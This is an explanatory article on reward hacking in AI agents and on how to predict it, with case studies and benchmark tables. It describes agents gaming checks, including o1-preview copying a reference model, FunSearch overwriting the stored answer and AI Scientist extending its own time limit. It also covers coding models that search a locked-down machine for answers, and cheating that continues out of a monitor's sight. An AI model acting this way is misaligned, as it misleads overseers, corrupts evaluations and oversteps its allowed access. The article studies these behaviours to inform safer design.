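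The technical report gives no measurements of how much the new training reduces cheating. Reward models can have loopholes too, as DeepSeek found, and penalising the cheating that a monitor catches may teach agents to cheat in ways it misses. Monitoring worked well in hindsight partly because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. In an earlier experiment that Vaid cites, researchers added such a monitor to the training reward, and the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

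OpenAI also notes that it often wants agents to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise during training. For example, an agent that works around a broken tool may be solving the problem or breaking out of its environment.

Vaid's experiments suggest that agents could help contain a cheat by warning each other. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Warnings therefore work much better if the automatic check has not already rewarded the cheat.

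## How far such behaviour can be predicted

Predicting how well a trained system will perform is often easier than predicting what methods it will use. OpenAI could have predicted that its agents would try hard to collect flags, but predicting that hundreds of them would look for help on another company's servers would have been much harder.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

The final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. The Elo formula turns a lead of D points into an expected score:

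1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 1,446 points gives a win probability of about 99.98%. An observer who trusts the ratings can confidently predict that AlphaGo Zero will win, but not which moves it will play. Someone who could predict each of its winning moves could play them too, and would be as strong as the program.

As a player becomes more skilled than an observer, the observer becomes less sure of the player's next move but more sure that the player will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described the difficulty of writing characters more intelligent than their author. He contrasts it with ordinary randomness. Suppose an observer gives accurate odds for a strong player's moves, so that moves rated 10% likely occur 10% of the time. A player who chose moves at random according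 to those odds would still play far worse, because the strong player's choices depend on features of the position that the observer doesn't understand.

An observer who can't predict a system's exact moves can still rule out illegal ones and many bad ones. The more important limit is that the observer can predict success only at whatever the system is good at achieving, which for a trained agent is usually its reward. The reward was for winning in Go and for points in CoastRunners, so an observer could correctly predict that the CoastRunners boat would score highly, but not that it would finish the race.

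Forecasts of the result can also be wrong. KataGo's rating did not indicate that an amateur could beat it repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues recount a case in which a search program did better than its designer, the physicist Mario Krenn, thought possible. The program combined standard laboratory parts into experiments that entangle photons, which means linking their properties. Krenn allowed it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three linked colours. He assumed that each crystal would produce one pair, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 linked states. Within a week, the program had found a design with ten. In this design, all the photons came from one crystal or the other, with the source left undetermined, which added a possibility that Krenn had not counted.

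### Asking what the scorer rewards

If an agent is likely to become good at earning reward, a designer can ask which behaviour would earn the most, instead of what a person would do. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a traffic simulation where this question would have helped. An agent controlled a car joining a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which let the other cars drive faster.

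Keeping a car on a highway ramp can raise the average speed of traffic while making the average journey longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 19 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp for five minutes, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. While it waits, the average speed across the highway and ramp is 23.75 metres per second instead of 20. But the waiting car still needs 40 seconds to drive the kilometre afterwards, so its journey takes 340 seconds and the average journey time rises from 50 seconds to 55. A person asked to keep traffic moving would probably not think of parking a car, but a designer who looked for ways to raise the average speed might think of it.

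Asking what the easiest way to pass a check would be also helps predict what language models will do. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a program that trains a model, without changing what the program does. After several failed attempts, o1-preview copied an existing reference model and added a little random noise so that the copy would look newly trained. If a check only compares the result with a reference, copying the reference is the easiest way to pass.

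A designer trying to predict shortcuts has to consider the software that computes the score as well as the formula for it. FunSearch, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems, found where the computer's memory held the correct answer and changed it to one that was easier to match. Someone who read only the formula would have missed this possibility.

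The designer also has to think of the behaviour before ranking it. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, an agent flying a plane in the video game *Riverraid* earned reward for surviving without shooting. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. A plane that never moves obviously can't crash, but a designer who didn't know about the bug had no reason to consider that strategy.

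A flawed reward does not always lead to bad behaviour. Four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested did not lower the true reward. In *Riverraid*, larger networks generally shot less but survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their ordinary game score rose too.

### Extrapolating from weaker systems

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a small agent's behaviour indicates what a larger one will do. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly at some size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. A designer who had tested only the smaller agents on the traffic task would have seen cars merging normally.

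In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found much smoother changes. They studied learned reward models of the kind DeepSeek used for R1. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then selected answers that a proxy rated highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked how the gold model rated them.

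In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, followed this formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the selected answers, and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, selecting for a higher proxy score lowers the gold score. For reinforcement learning, βd becomes β log d.

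Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. This was a real forecast, but over a shorter range than the 60-fold increase in answers suggests, because the KL divergence rose only from about 6 to 10.

Later studies support the view that the curves are smooth, but not that one curve fits every case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data don't establish that the reinforcement-learning formula is the right one.

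Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their formula, the true gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The formula also gives designers a reason not to allow much more optimisation than their data can support.

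*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimising an imperfect proxy need not make the true reward rise and then fall. If the proxy always overstates the true reward by the same amount, it ranks every answer correctly, and optimising it does no harm. The shape of the curve depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

The curves also require a gold score, which designers of most real tasks don't have. Even with one, a curve for the average score predicts how much quality will fall but not what the system will do.

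*SimHack* predicts the training step at which half of a model's attempts are cheats. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict this step for eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. Its error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of the same plan. The simulator probably did better because the timing varies so much by chance that five runs give only a rough estimate.

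The researchers also used it to choose the order of the training problems. In real training, cheating became dominant an average of 96.6% later with the chosen orders than with four ordinary ones. Starting with easy problems made this happen sooner, possibly because it left the hard problems, where correct answers are rare, until the end. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found more direct evidence for this explanation. Models that had stopped cheating went back to it sooner when researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each update.

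These are useful forecasts of how a known shortcut spreads. Deng and colleagues built the two loopholes into the tasks and knew how to detect them, so the simulator could not have revealed a third loophole.

Sudden changes in behaviour still occur. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that cheating in one coding environment appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that showed, when probed directly, that they could represent how the evaluator worked. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen this ability, while safety training partly kept models from using it to cheat. Probing might therefore reveal a model's ability to cheat before it does so.

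### Searching for shortcuts before release

Designers can also train agents to find shortcuts, then fix those shortcuts before anyone else encounters them. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, did this at Electronic Arts for the company's ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers spend hours looking for ways to score too easily against the computer-controlled goalie. The researchers trained an agent to look for them too, and limited its reaction speed so that a person could repeat what it found.

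The first 20 runs of ordinary reinforcement learning, each from a different random starting point, found only two strategies, although many others worked. Nine runs ended with a quick shot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand shot from the right. If each run had a 5% chance of ending with some third strategy, there would still be a 36% chance that none of the 20 would find it.

After each run, the researchers then changed the reward so that later agents earned nothing for repeating the strategy the agent had settled on, which meant scoring with the same type of shot from within two metres of the same place. In two series of ten runs, the agents found both original strategies and eight more. Six of the strategies were exploits that human testers had already found by the time the researchers first showed the method's results to the game's developers.

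The search still depended on people to define what made two strategies different and to judge which results were exploits and which were good hockey. Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers had not expected, and their software missed those strategies because it recorded only shots.

A test that finds no exploit is also weaker evidence than it seems. The two series found partly different strategies, so an exploit that doesn't reappear after a repair may have been missed. Fuchs and colleagues therefore advise testers to try the old exploit by hand. Rerunning the old agent isn't enough, because a slight change in the goalie can make that agent fail even if the weakness remains.

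Such searches are most useful when the designers can describe what would count as a new strategy. In hockey, they needed only the type and position of the shot. An agent with access to a computer has far more possible shortcuts, and it is much harder to say what makes one different from another.

### When cheating distorts the measurement

To forecast from tests of earlier systems, researchers need to know what those systems could do. METR (2026) had trouble establishing this in June when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find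 out what was in the hidden tests.

The treatment of cheating matters. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four.

| How cheating counts | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
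| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out discards evidence from some of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

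### Rates across models

It would be easier to predict cheating if each model had a stable rate of it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting a flaw:

| Model | Tasks completed | Rate of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |
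| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | – | 13.9% |

These models are all at least a generation old, so the table is a poor guide to current products. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, compares the last figure in the table with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that this training made exploits more common, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark.

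*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested newer models on 21 text games with deliberate loopholes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best combination of little cheating and frequent honest wins. But a model's cheating rate in one kind of game did not predict its rate in another, and rates varied widely even between loopholes of the same kind. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. If a model behaves differently when it can see a grader, a test measures its behaviour in only one of the two conditions.

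*EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling cheating rates from different tests. It recommends that researchers report what they counted as an attempt, whether the model could inspect the tests, how many runs they made and how they decided what was cheating. They should also report whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole. The number of runs matters most when the observed rate is zero, because a small number of runs can easily miss rare cheating.

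### What a collection of surprises can show

Many of these cases come from *AI Finds A Way*, a paper written to collect surprising results. Its 26 accounts include 16 that the researchers involved told for the first time. The rest come from published papers and interviews. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprises that arose while researchers were working on something else, and mostly left out staged tests that invite a model to deceive or blackmail someone. They sometimes contacted the people involved for more detail on the published accounts and interviews.

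This makes the collection good evidence that surprises recur. They appear in games, robotics, mathematics and physics, across different organisations and learning methods, so they can't all come from one faulty algorithm or one careless laboratory. Most of them also arose without a test designed to provoke them.

The collection can't show how common surprises are, because nobody counted the projects that went as planned. Twenty-six cases would be 2.6% of 1,000 projects but only 0.026% of 100,000. Researchers are also more likely to remember and retell striking failures than dull ones, and some shortcuts presumably go unnoticed. For the same reasons, comparing the numbers of discoveries and exploits in the collection doesn't show which is more common in practice.

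### Would better specifications and checks be enough?

One could argue that all these cases resulted from ordinary engineering faults. On this view, someone rewarded the wrong thing or left a loophole, and more careful specifications and checks would have prevented the problem.

In a nuclear fusion experiment, researchers trained an agent to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a reactor. The agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible, but it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The researchers then retrained the agent without control of those coils, and it still succeeded. The fix worked because the agent had a short list of possible actions and no way to regain control of the coils.

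Repairs are less reliable when the agent can affect its own limits. The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit for each experiment. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes edited its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In Go, repairs stopped known attacks but not new ones.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested what coding models do after someone has blocked a way to look up the answer. The 20 tasks came from three large software projects. Gui removed every later version of the code that might contain the answer, cut off the internet and made the files read-only. Nearly all of the nine models still looked for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. One reasoned that people who build such tests often copy a project as it was before the repair, and suspected that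 the copy might still contain the repair. It searched the project's history, tried the network, searched the rest of the computer, and finally worked out its own plan.

The repair therefore stopped the models from copying the answer but not from searching for it. On a less isolated computer, the same search could reach passwords or other people's files. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but the study didn't examine their training. Its definition of cheating was also broad enough to include some searches of installed software that an honest programmer might make.

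Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only flagged action was looking up installed packages in a task about building software, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. So the habit isn't inevitable in a capable coding model, though 20 tasks are too few to show that Opus 4.8 is free of it.

Deng and colleagues, citing an August 2026 post by Anthropic, report that new loopholes had begun to appear faster than people could filter or fix them.

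A fall in detected cheating may mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. To find out whether it had, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they don't normally get when they test a model before release.
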